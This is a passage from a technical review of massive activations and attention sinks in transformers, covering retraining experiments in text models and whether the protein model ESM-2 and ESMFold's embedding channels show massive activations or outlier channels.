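The test zeroes the values only at the layer where they first appear, which may explain some of the harmless cases. In LLaMA2-7B, a single layer supplies almost all of the final value, so nothing replaces it. In Falcon-2-11B the values rise in several steps, and in OPT they build up over many layers, so later layers can restore much of what the test removed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw a similar effect in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, where massive activations develop in more than one stage and removing any single stage only partly undid their effects. A small change in perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a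 model can run without massive activations, unless the values also stay small in later layers.

Owen and colleagues also retested the explicit biases by training new models. In a GPT-2 model trained on 50 billion tokens, the biases again shrank the largest activations, but the model did worse throughout training on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a passage. The team then trained six versions of a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA-style model on 100 billion tokens each. Dynamic tanh replaces each normalization step with $\gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$, applied to each number separately. Target variance rescaling (TVR) keeps the spread of the weights near a chosen level during training.

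| Version | Largest activation | Median | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Explicit biases | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| Dynamic tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| TVR | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Explicit biases and TVR | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| Dynamic tanh and TVR | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

Owen and colleagues conclude that explicit biases fail in this model. The largest activation did not shrink, but the median roughly quadrupled, so the largest is only about 490 times the median, below the usual threshold of 1,000. The attention pattern is clearer evidence. Attention went to the extra key from layer 3 to layer 6 and then returned to the start token, so the bias replaced the sink in only part of the network.

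The three versions with TVR, two of which had no massive activations, did at least as well as the standard one. A model of this size can therefore learn to do without massive activations without performing worse on these tasks. Attention still concentrated on a few tokens in every version.

### Training models without massive activations

In *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues took this approach further by training many versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-style model from scratch, mostly on 100 billion tokens each. For each version they measured perplexity, the largest activation and the sink ratio, which is roughly the share of attention heads that strongly favor the first token.

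| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, set by the hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head, fixed after training | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
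| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The versions with modified normalization kept their attention sinks even though the largest activations shrank by a factor of 7 to 41. Sinks therefore don't require massive activations. In the last row, activations were ten times larger than usual, but there were far fewer sinks. Training the standard version on twice as much text also raised the sink ratio, to 63.3%, but lowered the largest activation to 1,848.

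Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that the overlap between massive activations and sinks is "largely an architectural artifact" of pre-norm transformers. In their account, pre-norm allows large values to accumulate, and the model then uses the resulting constant rows to create sinks. Without those rows, the model learns another way to distinguish the first token.

They see the sinks themselves as a substitute for a gate, because a head can reduce its output by putting weight on the first token. This is useful when distant text doesn't help predict the next word. A gate that depends on the current hidden state removes the need for this, but a fixed gate does not. The result for long contexts is also consistent with this view, since the model no longer has to make predictions from short texts.

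The models in these experiments don't need massive activations, in the sense that training without them doesn't make predictions worse. However, perplexity differences of 0.1 or 0.2 could be noise if each version was trained only once, and the value of 520 could still count as massive, depending on the median.

These results are consistent with the collapse of LLaMA2, because zeroing tests what a model's existing weights depend on, and retraining tests whether different weights could do the same job. OLMo-2-7B has no massive activations, which shows that a released model can work without them. McClendon and colleagues also cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with an optimizer other than Adam, and that didn't develop the usual outliers.

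### Rescaling during training

Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, think large activations serve a function that other components can take over. They argue that when one value in a row is large, normalization shrinks the rest, so a model can use the large value to control the scale of the others. They trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens with different limits on large activations.

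| Version | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Values capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Values capped at 100 | Training failed | Training failed |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, values capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and gated normalization | 430 | 1.951 |
| Dynamic tanh | 73 | 2.216 |

Capping activations at 100 made training fail in the standard model. With gated attention, training finished even with a cap of 10, and the final loss was slightly lower than in the standard model. This strongly supports the idea that the model needs some way to rescale attention, but not necessarily massive activations. However, the caps also limit outlier channels, and much of the study is about those rather than massive activations.

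Qiu and colleagues and Sun, Canziani and colleagues report conflicting results for dynamic tanh. Qiu and colleagues could train the dynamic tanh model only at a much lower learning rate, and its loss corresponds to a perplexity about 29% higher than the standard model's. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no drop in performance. Differences in tuning may be responsible, since LeCun and Zhu, who co-wrote the second study, helped develop dynamic tanh. Until someone explains the gap, the versions with extra normalization or gates are better evidence that models can do without massive activations.

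### Limiting how tokens mix

When attention mixes too much information between tokens over many layers, their rows can all become alike. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a theory paper from ICML 2026, argues that sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, because attention weight that goes to the sink can't go to another token. It also argues that massive activations reduce mixing between the sink token and the ordinary tokens.

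The row with one entry at 2,000 shows how this second effect could work. After normalization, the sink token's own content makes up so little of the row that almost none of it reaches the tokens that attend to the sink. Without the large value, every token that puts half its attention on the sink would take in a large amount of that content.

The paper's intervention fits this explanation. Suppressing massive activations weakened the sinks, but removing the sink token's value vector brought them back. If sinks depended on massive activations only to make the key stand out, removing the value vector should not matter. If the explanation is right, a model with sinks needs some way to stop the sink token's content from spreading, and a massive activation is one way to do that.

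The theory is also meant to explain why explicit biases, gates and changes to normalization can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. The results for normalization fit this explanation. The results for gates fit less well, because adding a gate to each head in the 7-billion-parameter model removed most of the sinks along with the massive activations.

### Compression in the middle layers

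Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect massive activations to another pattern, in which the hidden states of middle layers seem to contain far less variety than those of early and late layers. They treat the hidden state as a matrix $X$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy of their squared shares is

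$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_m \sigma_m^2}$$

It is zero if every row lies along one direction and high if the rows spread evenly over many. Let $M$ be the squared length of the start token's row and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other rows. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad p_1 \ge \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}, \qquad c = \frac{M}{R}$$

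where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the other rows line up with the start token's. Suppose the start token's row has length 1,000 and 99 other rows have length 10. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 9,900, so one direction accounts for at least 99% of the total even if $\alpha$ is zero. The entropy can be at most about 0.14 bits, compared with a maximum of 6.6 bits for 100 rows.

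To test whether massive activations cause compression and attention sinks, researchers removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the start token in LLaMA-3-8B. Entropy in the middle layers then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The share of heads with a sink at the start token fell from between 85% and 100% to zero. Sinks depend on massive activations less consistently than compression does, and in some models they remained after the same kind of change.

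The loss of sinks is consistent with the experiments in which sinks survived without massive activations, because those models had learned to create sinks in another way and LLaMA-3-8B had no chance to do so.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that massive activations divide a text model into three phases. Tokens exchange information widely in roughly the first fifth of the layers. Sinks and compression then limit this exchange until about 85% of the way through, and the last layers refine the prediction. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers work best on hidden states from the middle of the network, while next-word prediction keeps improving to the end.

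The theorem proves that a large enough row causes compression, but not that the model benefits from it. In the example above, the entropy would be tiny even if the 99 ordinary rows all pointed in different directions. Measuring entropy without the start token would show whether the ordinary tokens lose variety too. Middle layers could also perform well because they come after the model has combined information across tokens but before it specializes in predicting the next one.

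### Do the large values come back?

In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tested whether massive activations arise because the hidden state both holds intermediate work and carries the final answer. The "Ledger Residuals" design separates these roles into two tables. Layers can write to and erase from a scratch table $D$, but they can only add to a protected table $C$. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from $C$ alone. If the conflict between the two roles causes massive activations, $C$ should not contain any.

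Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters and measured two properties of the largest channel. The channel ratio is the channel's average magnitude over all tokens divided by that of the median channel. Start-token concentration is the channel's magnitude at the first token divided by its average over all tokens. The table shows results for the larger models, whose perplexities were all between 55.4 and 57.7.

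| Version and table measured | Channel ratio | Start-token concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard hidden state | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Scratch table $D$ | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Protected table $C$ | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected table $C$, with stronger pressure to write rarely | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The protected table developed a large channel, strongest at the start token, and pressure to write less often made that pattern stronger. Vemula takes this as evidence that the model needs the feature and recreates it wherever it reads out its answer.

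The large values in these models look more like outlier channels than massive activations. Suppose a channel had a massive activation of 2,000 at the start token and values of 0.2 at 999 others, in a model where 0.2 is typical. Its channel ratio would be only 11, but its start-token concentration would be about 909. A concentration of 3.36 means that the channel is only 3.36 times as large at the start token as on average, and in the standard model it is no larger there than average.

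Copying could also explain the result. Each update to $C$ adds a transformed version of $D$, and at the start of training that transformation is an exact copy. Channel 22 is the largest in both tables, as expected from copying. Copying alone would not explain why the concentration is higher in $C$, but the gates that control when the model writes to $C$ might. Vemula trained only one model for each setting, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

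Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found better evidence that large values can return through another mechanism. They trained versions of a 1.28-billion-parameter LLaMA-style model whose value matrices could not filter out any channel. The massive activations became weaker but did not disappear, and the feed-forward blocks filtered out those channels more strongly instead. Perplexity rose from 14.21 to 14.67 when the value matrices were random and fixed, but only to 14.24 when they were trained. The experiment shows that massive activations survive a change to one set of weights. Because these models still used standard pre-norm, it does not show that the model would predict worse without massive activations.

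## Does ESM-2 have massive activations in the same sense?

ESM-2 contains activations thousands of times larger than the median, which is enough to pass the ratio test for a massive activation. Whether they are the same phenomenon as in LLaMA2 is less clear, because no published study appears to report which tokens they occur at. The one plot that shows positions comes from ESMFold, and its large values extend along whole channels, as in an outlier channel.

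### The layer profile of ESM-2 3B

Lu, Yan and colleagues plotted the three largest magnitudes and the median for each layer of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, the version inside ESMFold. The largest values grow with depth and reach 3,000 times the layer's median. They probably also pass the minimum magnitude of 100, since at that ratio the median only has to be above 0.033.

The profile differs in shape from LLaMA2-7B's, where layer 2 adds almost the whole value and later layers barely change it until layer 31 cancels it. Because a hidden state is a running total, steady growth suggests that many layers add to the same entries with the same sign. For example, thirty layers that each add 40 to one channel would produce 1,200 without any single layer making an unusually large addition. The top entry could also change from layer to layer, which we could only tell by checking its position at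 each layer.

Gradual growth occurs in text models both with and without massive activations. Falcon-2-11B has them and builds them up in several steps, and the largest values in the Gemma-3 models keep rising through the network. OLMo-2-7B doesn't have them, but according to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), its largest values also rise slowly, reaching between 30 and 40 in the final layers, compared with about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The ratio of 3,000 is therefore better evidence than the growth.

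*Model Internal Sleuthing* reports the same slow rise for LLaMA-3-8B, even though Oh and colleagues traced massive activations on that model's start token to layer 2. One possible reason is that the study, which is about how models represent words, left the first token out of its measurements. Whether the start token was measured also matters for ESM-2, because ESMFold discards the rows for the start and end tokens. If Lu, Yan and colleagues measured only the residues, their profile would not show a massive activation on the start token.

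LLaMA2's massive activations also disappear before the final output, whereas Lu, Yan and colleagues describe large values accumulating across ESM-2's layers. They suggest this may help explain why intermediate layers can be as informative as the last one. The weights ESMFold gives to ESM-2's layers don't support that suggestion. Liu, Fan and colleagues found that the final layer gets 0.90 of the weight, and training would presumably have favored earlier layers if large values had made the final one much less useful.

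### ESM-2 650M and a model without attention

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 with LC-PLM, their own 740-million-parameter protein model. ESM-2's largest activations exceeded 400 in some intermediate layers, while LC-PLM's stayed close to the median throughout. A value of 400 exceeds the minimum magnitude for a massive activation, but it would pass the ratio test only if the median were about 0.4 or lower.

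LC-PLM uses Mamba, a design that replaces attention with a running state. At each position $t$, a Mamba block uses three matrices, $A$, $B$ and $C$, to update the state $m_t$ from the input $x_t$ and to read an output $y_t$ from it:

$$m_t = A\,m_{t-1} + B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,m_t$$

LC-PLM scans the protein in both directions, so each residue receives information from both sides, as in ESM-2. But it has no softmax attention, so it doesn't have to distribute a fixed total weight across tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the recurrent structure prevents massive activations, but they don't identify the mechanism.

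The comparison can't isolate the cause because the two models differ in many other ways. The training settings below are for the ESM-2 models that Wang and colleagues trained themselves.

| | ESM-2 650M | LC-PLM 740M |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing between tokens | Softmax attention | Mamba scan in both directions |
| Separate feed-forward blocks | Yes | No |
| Gate that multiplies the mixed output | No | Yes |
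| Depth and width | 33 layers, 1,280 channels | 48 blocks, 1,536 channels |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Maximum gradient norm | 1.0 | 0.5 |

At least three of these differences could matter. LC-PLM has no feed-forward blocks, which are the main source of massive activations in text models. Gates on attention heads greatly reduced the largest activation in a 7-billion-parameter text model. Weight decay is ten times stronger in LC-PLM. If the peak height followed the $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\text{wd}}}$ rule that McClendon and colleagues found in small text models, that difference alone would reduce a value of 400 to about 126.

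Wang and colleagues evaluated both their own version of ESM-2 and Meta's released ESM-2 650M, which was trained on about ten times as much data. Their appendix on massive activations doesn't specify which of the two they measured.

The result still shows that pre-norm and residual connections don't produce massive activations on their own, since LC-PLM normalizes each block's input and adds the block's output to a running total. Modeling proteins doesn't seem to require massive activations either. When both models were trained on 100 billion tokens, LC-PLM predicted the structures of protein complexes better than ESM-2, with an average TM-score of 0.50 against 0.41.

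A cleaner experiment would change one component at a time, for example by retraining ESM-2 with gated attention but the same data, size and weight decay. The reverse experiment would add feed-forward blocks to LC-PLM.

### Other reports of large values

*TurboESM* (Hu, Wang and Liu, 2026), a paper on reducing ESM-2's memory use, describes several kinds of outlier in the 650-million-parameter model. Some channels are 10 to 100 times larger than the median at every position in every sequence. Short spikes also occur at biologically important residues, such as those that carry out an enzyme's chemical reaction. The outliers get worse with depth, especially in layers 25 to 33. This description is weak evidence because the paper gives no plot or table to support it.

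Even if the reported range is accurate, 10 to 100 times the median is well below the usual ratio for massive activations. Hu and colleagues argue that protein models have sharper outliers than text models because the protein alphabet has only 20 standard amino acids. The range they report doesn't fit that claim, since the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, a text model, is about 13,000 times the median.

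Hu and colleagues find the worst outliers in the last quarter of the network, while Wang and colleagues emphasize the intermediate layers. Both could be right if ESM-2 has isolated peaks in its middle layers and uniformly large channels in its late ones. The difference may also arise because one paper reports magnitudes and the other reports ratios.

ESM-C 300M, a later protein model from EvolutionaryScale, may have isolated peaks. An informal analysis of its hidden states found that many proteins have a few residues whose vectors are nearly perpendicular to all the others, including each other. Before normalization, these vectors are often very long. In one bacterial enzyme, such residues stand out in the middle layers.

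ESM-C has large values at only a few tokens, as models with massive activations do, but the directions of its long rows don't fit that pattern. Rows dominated by the same channel are almost parallel, as in LLaMA2-7B. If ESM-C's long rows are perpendicular to each other, they can't share one dominant channel. Each row might have its own dominant channel, or its length might come from many moderately large entries. The analysis measured whole rows, so it can't distinguish these possibilities, and it left open which residues the long rows belong to.

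### Massive activations or outlier channels?

The only published plot of these values by position comes from Lu, Yan and colleagues, and it shows large values in channels 37, 274 and 641 throughout the protein. Mingjie Sun, who led the paper that named massive activations, helped produce the plot. Lu, Yan and colleagues treat "massive activations" and "outlier features" as the same phenomenon. Sun and colleagues distinguish them because only outlier features are large at most tokens.

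It is also unclear whether these channels belong to ESM-2. The plot's caption attributes them to ESM-2's embeddings, but the main text places the measurements between ESM-2's output and the folding trunk. ESM-2 3B has 2,560 channels and the trunk's input has 1,024. All three channel numbers are below 1,024, which would happen about 6% of the time if the channels were picked at random from 2,560. They are therefore probably channels of the trunk's input.

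The location matters because ESMFold normalizes ESM-2's output and then mixes its channels in two linear steps, so channel 274 after those steps has no special connection to channel 274 before them. Linear steps also usually add a learned offset to each channel, and a large offset would make a channel large at every residue regardless of ESM-2's output.

Applying both definitions to the published evidence gives a mixed result:

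| Definition | Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Massive activation | Magnitude above 100 | Met in the 650M model; likely in the 3B model |
| | About 1,000 times the median | Met in the 3B model; uncertain in the 650M model |
| | Present at very few tokens | Not shown for ESM-2 |
| Outlier channel | Magnitude of at least 6.0 | Met by the three ESMFold channels, whose means exceed 20 in magnitude |
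| | At 6% or more of tokens | Met by the same three channels |
| | In at least 25% of layers | Not shown; layers 25 to 33 would be 27% of the 650M model |

The outlier-channel thresholds apply only roughly here, because Dettmers and colleagues used them on the inputs of attention and feed-forward matrices, but the three ESMFold channels still look much more like outlier channels than massive activations. Some values in ESM-2's own hidden states are extreme, but there isn't enough evidence to tell whether they are massive activations or belong to outlier channels.

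The distinction affects what the values can do. Suppose one channel dominates every row equally. Normalization then gives that channel nearly the same value at every token, which adds the same vector $u$ to every key. If $k'_j$ is the rest of token $j$'s key, the attention score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot (k'_j + u)}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{q_i \cdot k'_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + \frac{q_i \cdot u}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

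The last term is the same for every $j$, so softmax cancels it and the attention weights don't change. But ESM-2 rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so in ESM-2 the term depends on the distance between the two tokens. It could make a head favor nearby residues, but it can't make one token the sink for the whole protein. A massive activation can do so because it makes one token's key different from the others.

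*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that, in text models, last-layer channels with extreme values for most inputs generally help the model predict frequent words. An outlier channel in ESM-2 might similarly raise the probability of common amino acids such as leucine. If so, zeroing the channel should make ESM-2 predict leucine less often.

### What a token-by-channel plot would show

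A token-by-channel plot puts tokens on one axis, channels on another and magnitude on the third. A massive activation appears as an isolated peak, and an outlier channel as a ridge running across all tokens. A useful number to go with the plot is the largest magnitude in a channel divided by that channel's own median:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\max_t |h[t,c]|}{\operatorname{median}_t |h[t,c]|}$$

The table uses invented values for a hidden state with an overall median of 0.3. All three cases would look identical in a profile that compared only the largest value with the median.

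| Pattern in one channel | Largest value ÷ overall median | $\rho_c$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at one token, about 0.3 elsewhere | 3,333 | 3,333 | Massive activation |
| Between 900 and 1,000 at every token | 3,333 | About 1.05 | Outlier channel |
| 1,000 at one token, about 30 elsewhere | 3,333 | 33 | Outlier channel with a peak |

The plot would support the label "massive activation" in ESM-2 only if it showed isolated peaks in the same few channels across many proteins. It should include the start and end tokens, cover several layers, and use values from before any final normalization, which would shrink the peaks. The affected tokens could differ between proteins, as they do between images in CLIP and DINOv2. The same data could test whether the affected channels spike together in nearly fixed proportions, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues expect.

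*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports such measurements for a robot-control model that takes images and text as input. The large entry belongs to the start token and appears in layers 1 through 17. Its magnitude is above 100 and between 1,049 and 3,784 times the median. The ratio for ESM-2 3B is similar, but it was reported without the token or layers.

### Which explanations carry over to ESM-2?

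Explanations that depend on a causal mask don't apply directly to ESM-2. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes a common account in which early tokens absorb spare attention because every later token can attend to them. In ESM-2, all tokens are equally visible, so visibility can't explain why one would absorb more than another. *What Makes Position Zero Special* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the first-token sink in causal models to two blocks, but that mechanism may not exist in a model without the mask.

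ESM-2 could still distinguish its start and end tokens, because each has its own embedding. In Gemma-2-2B, the start token develops massive activations wherever it appears, so a token's identity alone can trigger them.

The feed-forward explanation doesn't depend on a mask either, since the block processes each row separately. But the quadratic amplification found in LLaMA2-7B does not apply to ESM-2, because it depends on gated blocks and ESM-2's are ungated. Suppose a normalized row in ESM-2 3B has length 50.6 and points in the same direction as a weight row of length 2. Their dot product is about 101, so an ungated block needs an output weight of about 10 to reach 1,000. A gated block can multiply two such products to get about 10,200, so it needs an output weight of only 0.1.

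A sudden jump is therefore harder to produce in ESM-2, which might favor gradual growth. A jump is still possible, because GPT-2 has massive activations with ungated blocks.

ESM-2's attention weights must also sum to one. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which removes this constraint, and attention sinks did not emerge in models with up to 1 billion parameters. The experiment used causal models, but the constraint is the same in bidirectional models, so it should also favor a constant key or a short value vector in ESM-2.

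BERT, an older bidirectional text model from Google, suggests where ESM-2's sinks might be. Like ESM-2, it learns by filling in hidden tokens and has special tokens at both ends of its input. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that BERT gives disproportionate attention to its separator token in most layers. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, adds that the deeper layers also favor the class token at the start. However, BERT normalizes the hidden state after every addition, so its sinks are poor evidence about whether ESM-2 has massive activations.

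Diffusion language models, which are newer bidirectional text models that fill in hidden tokens over many steps, show less regular patterns. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found sinks in the middle and near the end of the text as well as at the start. Some moved between steps in LLaDA-8B, while those in MMaDA-8B mostly stayed in place. Blocking attention to the strongest sinks does little harm in such models, according to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, whereas it can severely damage causal ones. Even if ESM-2 has sinks, it may not depend on them as LLaMA2 does.

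### Attention sinks in protein models

No published study appears to measure how much attention ESM-2's start and end tokens receive. In image models, *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) counts a sink when at least 90% of the tokens in an attention head put at least half of their attention on the same token. This rule doesn't assume a causal mask or a particular position for the sink, so researchers could apply it to ESM-2 unchanged.

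The closest measurements come from two newer models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how these models recognize repeated segments in about 3,000 natural proteins. They sorted the attention heads that mattered most for this task into three groups and measured the attention from residues to the start and end tokens. The last column shows the average attention to one of these two tokens.

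| Model | What the heads attend to | Heads | Attention per boundary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-3 | Fixed distances along the chain | 99 | 0.006 |
| | The matching residue in the other repeat | 7 | 0.051 |
| | Particular amino acids | 43 | 0.043 |
| ESM-C | Fixed distances along the chain | 62 | 0.008 |
| | The matching residue in the other repeat | 12 | 0.072 |
| | Particular amino acids | 28 | 0.076 |

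If attention were spread evenly over a protein of 300 residues and its two boundary tokens, each token would receive about 0.003 of the total. The highest value in the table is about 23 times that, but the two boundary tokens together receive about 0.15, far below the 0.89 that Mao and colleagues measured for the first token in one layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B.

These figures probably understate any sinks. Pomerants and colleagues included only 149 of ESM-3's 1,152 heads and 102 of ESM-C's 648, chosen because they help recognize repeats. Heads with nothing to contribute are the most likely to attend to a sink. Averaging also hides differences between heads, and the researchers noticed several that attend to the boundary tokens in some proteins.

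An older protein model gives a similar hint. *Pre-training Protein Language Models with Label-Agnostic Binding Pairs Enhances Performance* (2020) describes one early layer that attends mostly to the start token and another that attends to both the start and end tokens. The paper bases this on inspecting attention patterns and gives no overall measurement.

In ESM-2, attention concentrates on a few residues. In *Paying attention to attention*, Nayar, Tartici and Altman (2025) ran the 650-million-parameter model on 20,085 human proteins. For each layer, they averaged the attention heads, added up the attention each residue received, and divided by the highest total. They looked for the layer with the sharpest break between a few high values and the rest. This layer was between 6 and 14 in 90% of proteins, and was most often layer 10. The number of high-attention residues was between one and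 nine in 90% of proteins.

Nayar and colleagues interpret these residues as functionally important. In proteins with a known active site, where the chemical reaction takes place, 40.9% of the high-attention residues were within 8 Å of it, compared with 3.8% of randomly chosen residues. A typical attention sink receives attention regardless of its content, so this result suggests that the attention to these residues is more specific. Both interpretations could be true, because a model could use a distinctive residue as a sink and still select it for biological reasons.

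The method doesn't show how concentrated the attention is, because dividing by the highest total sets the top residue to 1 whether it receives 5% or 80% of the attention. The attention tables also have one row and column per residue, which suggests they leave out the start and end tokens.

Like the long rows in ESM-C, these high-attention residues are few, stand out in the middle layers, and vary from protein to protein. Measuring ESM-2's hidden states at these residues would show whether they also have unusually large activations, and whether those activations occur in the same channels.

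## What happens to ESMFold when its largest channels are removed?

Setting three of the 1,024 channels that enter ESMFold's folding trunk to zero ruins its predictions. When Lu, Yan and colleagues did this for 64 proteins, the average TM-score fell from 0.97 to 0.14. The trunk depends on these channels, but it is less clear whether it needs information they carry about each protein or only a constant they supply.

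### The point of intervention

The experiment changes the embedding, the table that passes from ESM-2 to the trunk. In Meta's code, the embedding of residue $i$ is

$$x_i = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}\!\left(\sum_{\ell=0}^{36} w_\ell\, h_{\ell,i}\right) + b_1\right) + b_2 + e(a_i)$$

where $h_{\ell,i}$ is the residue's row after ESM-2's layer $\ell$, $w_\ell$ is the learned weight of that layer, and $e(a_i)$ is the learned vector for the residue's amino acid type. Each of the 1,024 channels in $x_i$ therefore mixes all 2,560 ESM-2 channels from all 37 tables.

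Lu, Yan and colleagues call these steps linear projections, but the code has a ReLU between the two matrices. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their averages are positive. A row of $W_2$ with mostly positive weights would therefore produce a large value at every residue, as would a large entry in the offset $b_2$, so the large channels could come from either. Comparing $b_2$ with the average values of the three channels would show how much of each average comes from the offset.

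In slides from October 2024, Lu, Yan and colleagues clarify that the channels they removed were 3 of the embedding's 1,024. The paper doesn't explicitly identify them, but they were almost certainly channels 37, 274 and 641, the ones it plots by position.

### How large are the three channels?

The paper reports that the largest activations in ESM-2's layers are up to 3,000 times the median activation, and that some channels in ESMFold's embedding have means up to 3,000 times larger than those of other channels.

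The figure for the embedding is a much weaker measure of how extreme the values are, because a channel's mean can be close to zero when its positive and negative values cancel. Suppose one channel stays near 30, while another varies between −1 and 1 and averages 0.01. The ratio of their means is 3,000, but the first channel's values are only about 60 times the second's typical magnitude of 0.5.

Lu, Yan and colleagues removed the channels with "mean absolute values >20". Individual values in these channels might exceed 100, the minimum magnitude for a massive activation, but a mean above 20 doesn't guarantee that.

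The wording of the cut-off is also ambiguous. It could refer to the absolute value of a channel's mean or to the mean of its absolute values. A channel that switches between 25 and −25 would pass only the second test, and it would be far from constant. The accompanying plot shows each channel's mean, so the first reading is more likely.

### The collapse

The 64 proteins were a random sample from CATH, a database that sorts protein domains by structure. The starting score of 0.97 is well above ESMFold's average of 0.83 on the recently solved structures in CAMEO. One likely reason is that CATH takes its domains from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive that also supplied ESMFold's experimental training structures. So the test probably used proteins that were easy for ESMFold to predict.

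The TM-score formula lets us express the damage as a distance. For a protein of 150 residues, the formula's distance scale $d_0$ is about 4.6 Å. If every residue were misplaced by the same distance, a score of 0.97 would correspond to an error of 0.8 Å, and a score of 0.14 to an error of 11.3 Å, which is large enough that the predicted fold is essentially unrelated to the real one.

ESMFold's confidence score, pLDDT, also fell. This is weak additional evidence, since removing the channels can disturb the score itself, but it does show that the wrong structures received lower confidence scores than the right ones had.

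Removing ESM-2's contribution altogether is similarly destructive. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) did this on 17 proteins from CASP14 in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*. The root-mean-square distance (RMSD) between matching atoms in the predicted and experimental structures rose from 3.1 Å to 15.1 Å.

Zeroing all of ESM-2's tables removes everything ESM-2 had inferred about the protein, but the formula for $x_i$ still gives the trunk a constant from the learned offsets, plus the amino acid's own vector. Zeroing three channels leaves the other 1,021 intact, with whatever ESM-2 information they hold. Since both interventions ruin the structure, we can't tell from a low score alone which kind of loss caused it.

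### What zeroing takes away

Suppose a channel has values close to 30 at every residue, and a linear layer multiplies it by 0.5 for one output and by −0.2 for another. The table shows what each intervention subtracts from the two outputs.

| Residue | Channel value | Subtracted by zeroing | Subtracted by mean replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2 | (15.10, −6.04) | (0.10, −0.04) |
| 2 | 29.8 | (14.90, −5.96) | (−0.10, 0.04) |
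| 3 | 30.0 | (15.00, −6.00) | (0, 0) |

Zeroing the largest channels subtracts almost the same vector, about (15, −6), from every residue's representation. That vector contains no information about the protein, but the rest of the network was trained with it present. Replacing the channels with their means would leave the vector almost unchanged.

Zeroing the largest channels can also disturb all the others, because each trunk block normalizes a residue's row before computing its updates. If three of the row's 1,024 channels are at 30 and the rest have a typical size of 1, the row's standard deviation is about 1.9. Zeroing the three channels reduces it to about 1, so the other channels enter the block nearly twice as large. If their typical size were 0.3, they would enter about 5.5 times as large.

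The missing constant can also change which information passes into the pair representation. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues write the quantities that a trunk block computes for residues $i$ and $j$ as

$$\phi_{ij} = [\,u_i \odot v_j\,;\; u_i - v_j\,]$$

where $u_i$ and $v_j$ are linear functions of the two residues' rows. If a constant channel adds $a$ to every $u_i$, the product becomes

$$(u_i + a) \odot v_j = u_i \odot v_j + a \odot v_j$$

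The extra term passes residue $j$'s features into the pair table, scaled by the constant. With $u_i = 0.3$, $v_j = -0.2$ and $a = 5$, the product is −1.06, compared with −0.06 without the constant. So a channel that is identical at every residue can affect how strongly the trunk uses information from other channels.

Every recycling pass in Meta's code starts from the same embedding, so each one also starts without the embedding's usual contribution to the zeroed channels. The blocks could partly refill those channels.

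### Are the three channels really constant?

Some evidence suggests that the largest channels are nearly constant, which would make the collapse easy to explain. The same channels are large throughout a protein, and Lu, Yan and colleagues found that each channel's statistics varied little between CATH and two large sequence collections, UniRef and Pfam. They took this as a sign that massive activations don't depend on the input.

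A channel can have stable statistics without being constant, however. If it is 10 at half of all residues and 50 at the other half, it has a mean of 30 and the same standard deviation in any large collection, but it could still distinguish two kinds of residue perfectly.

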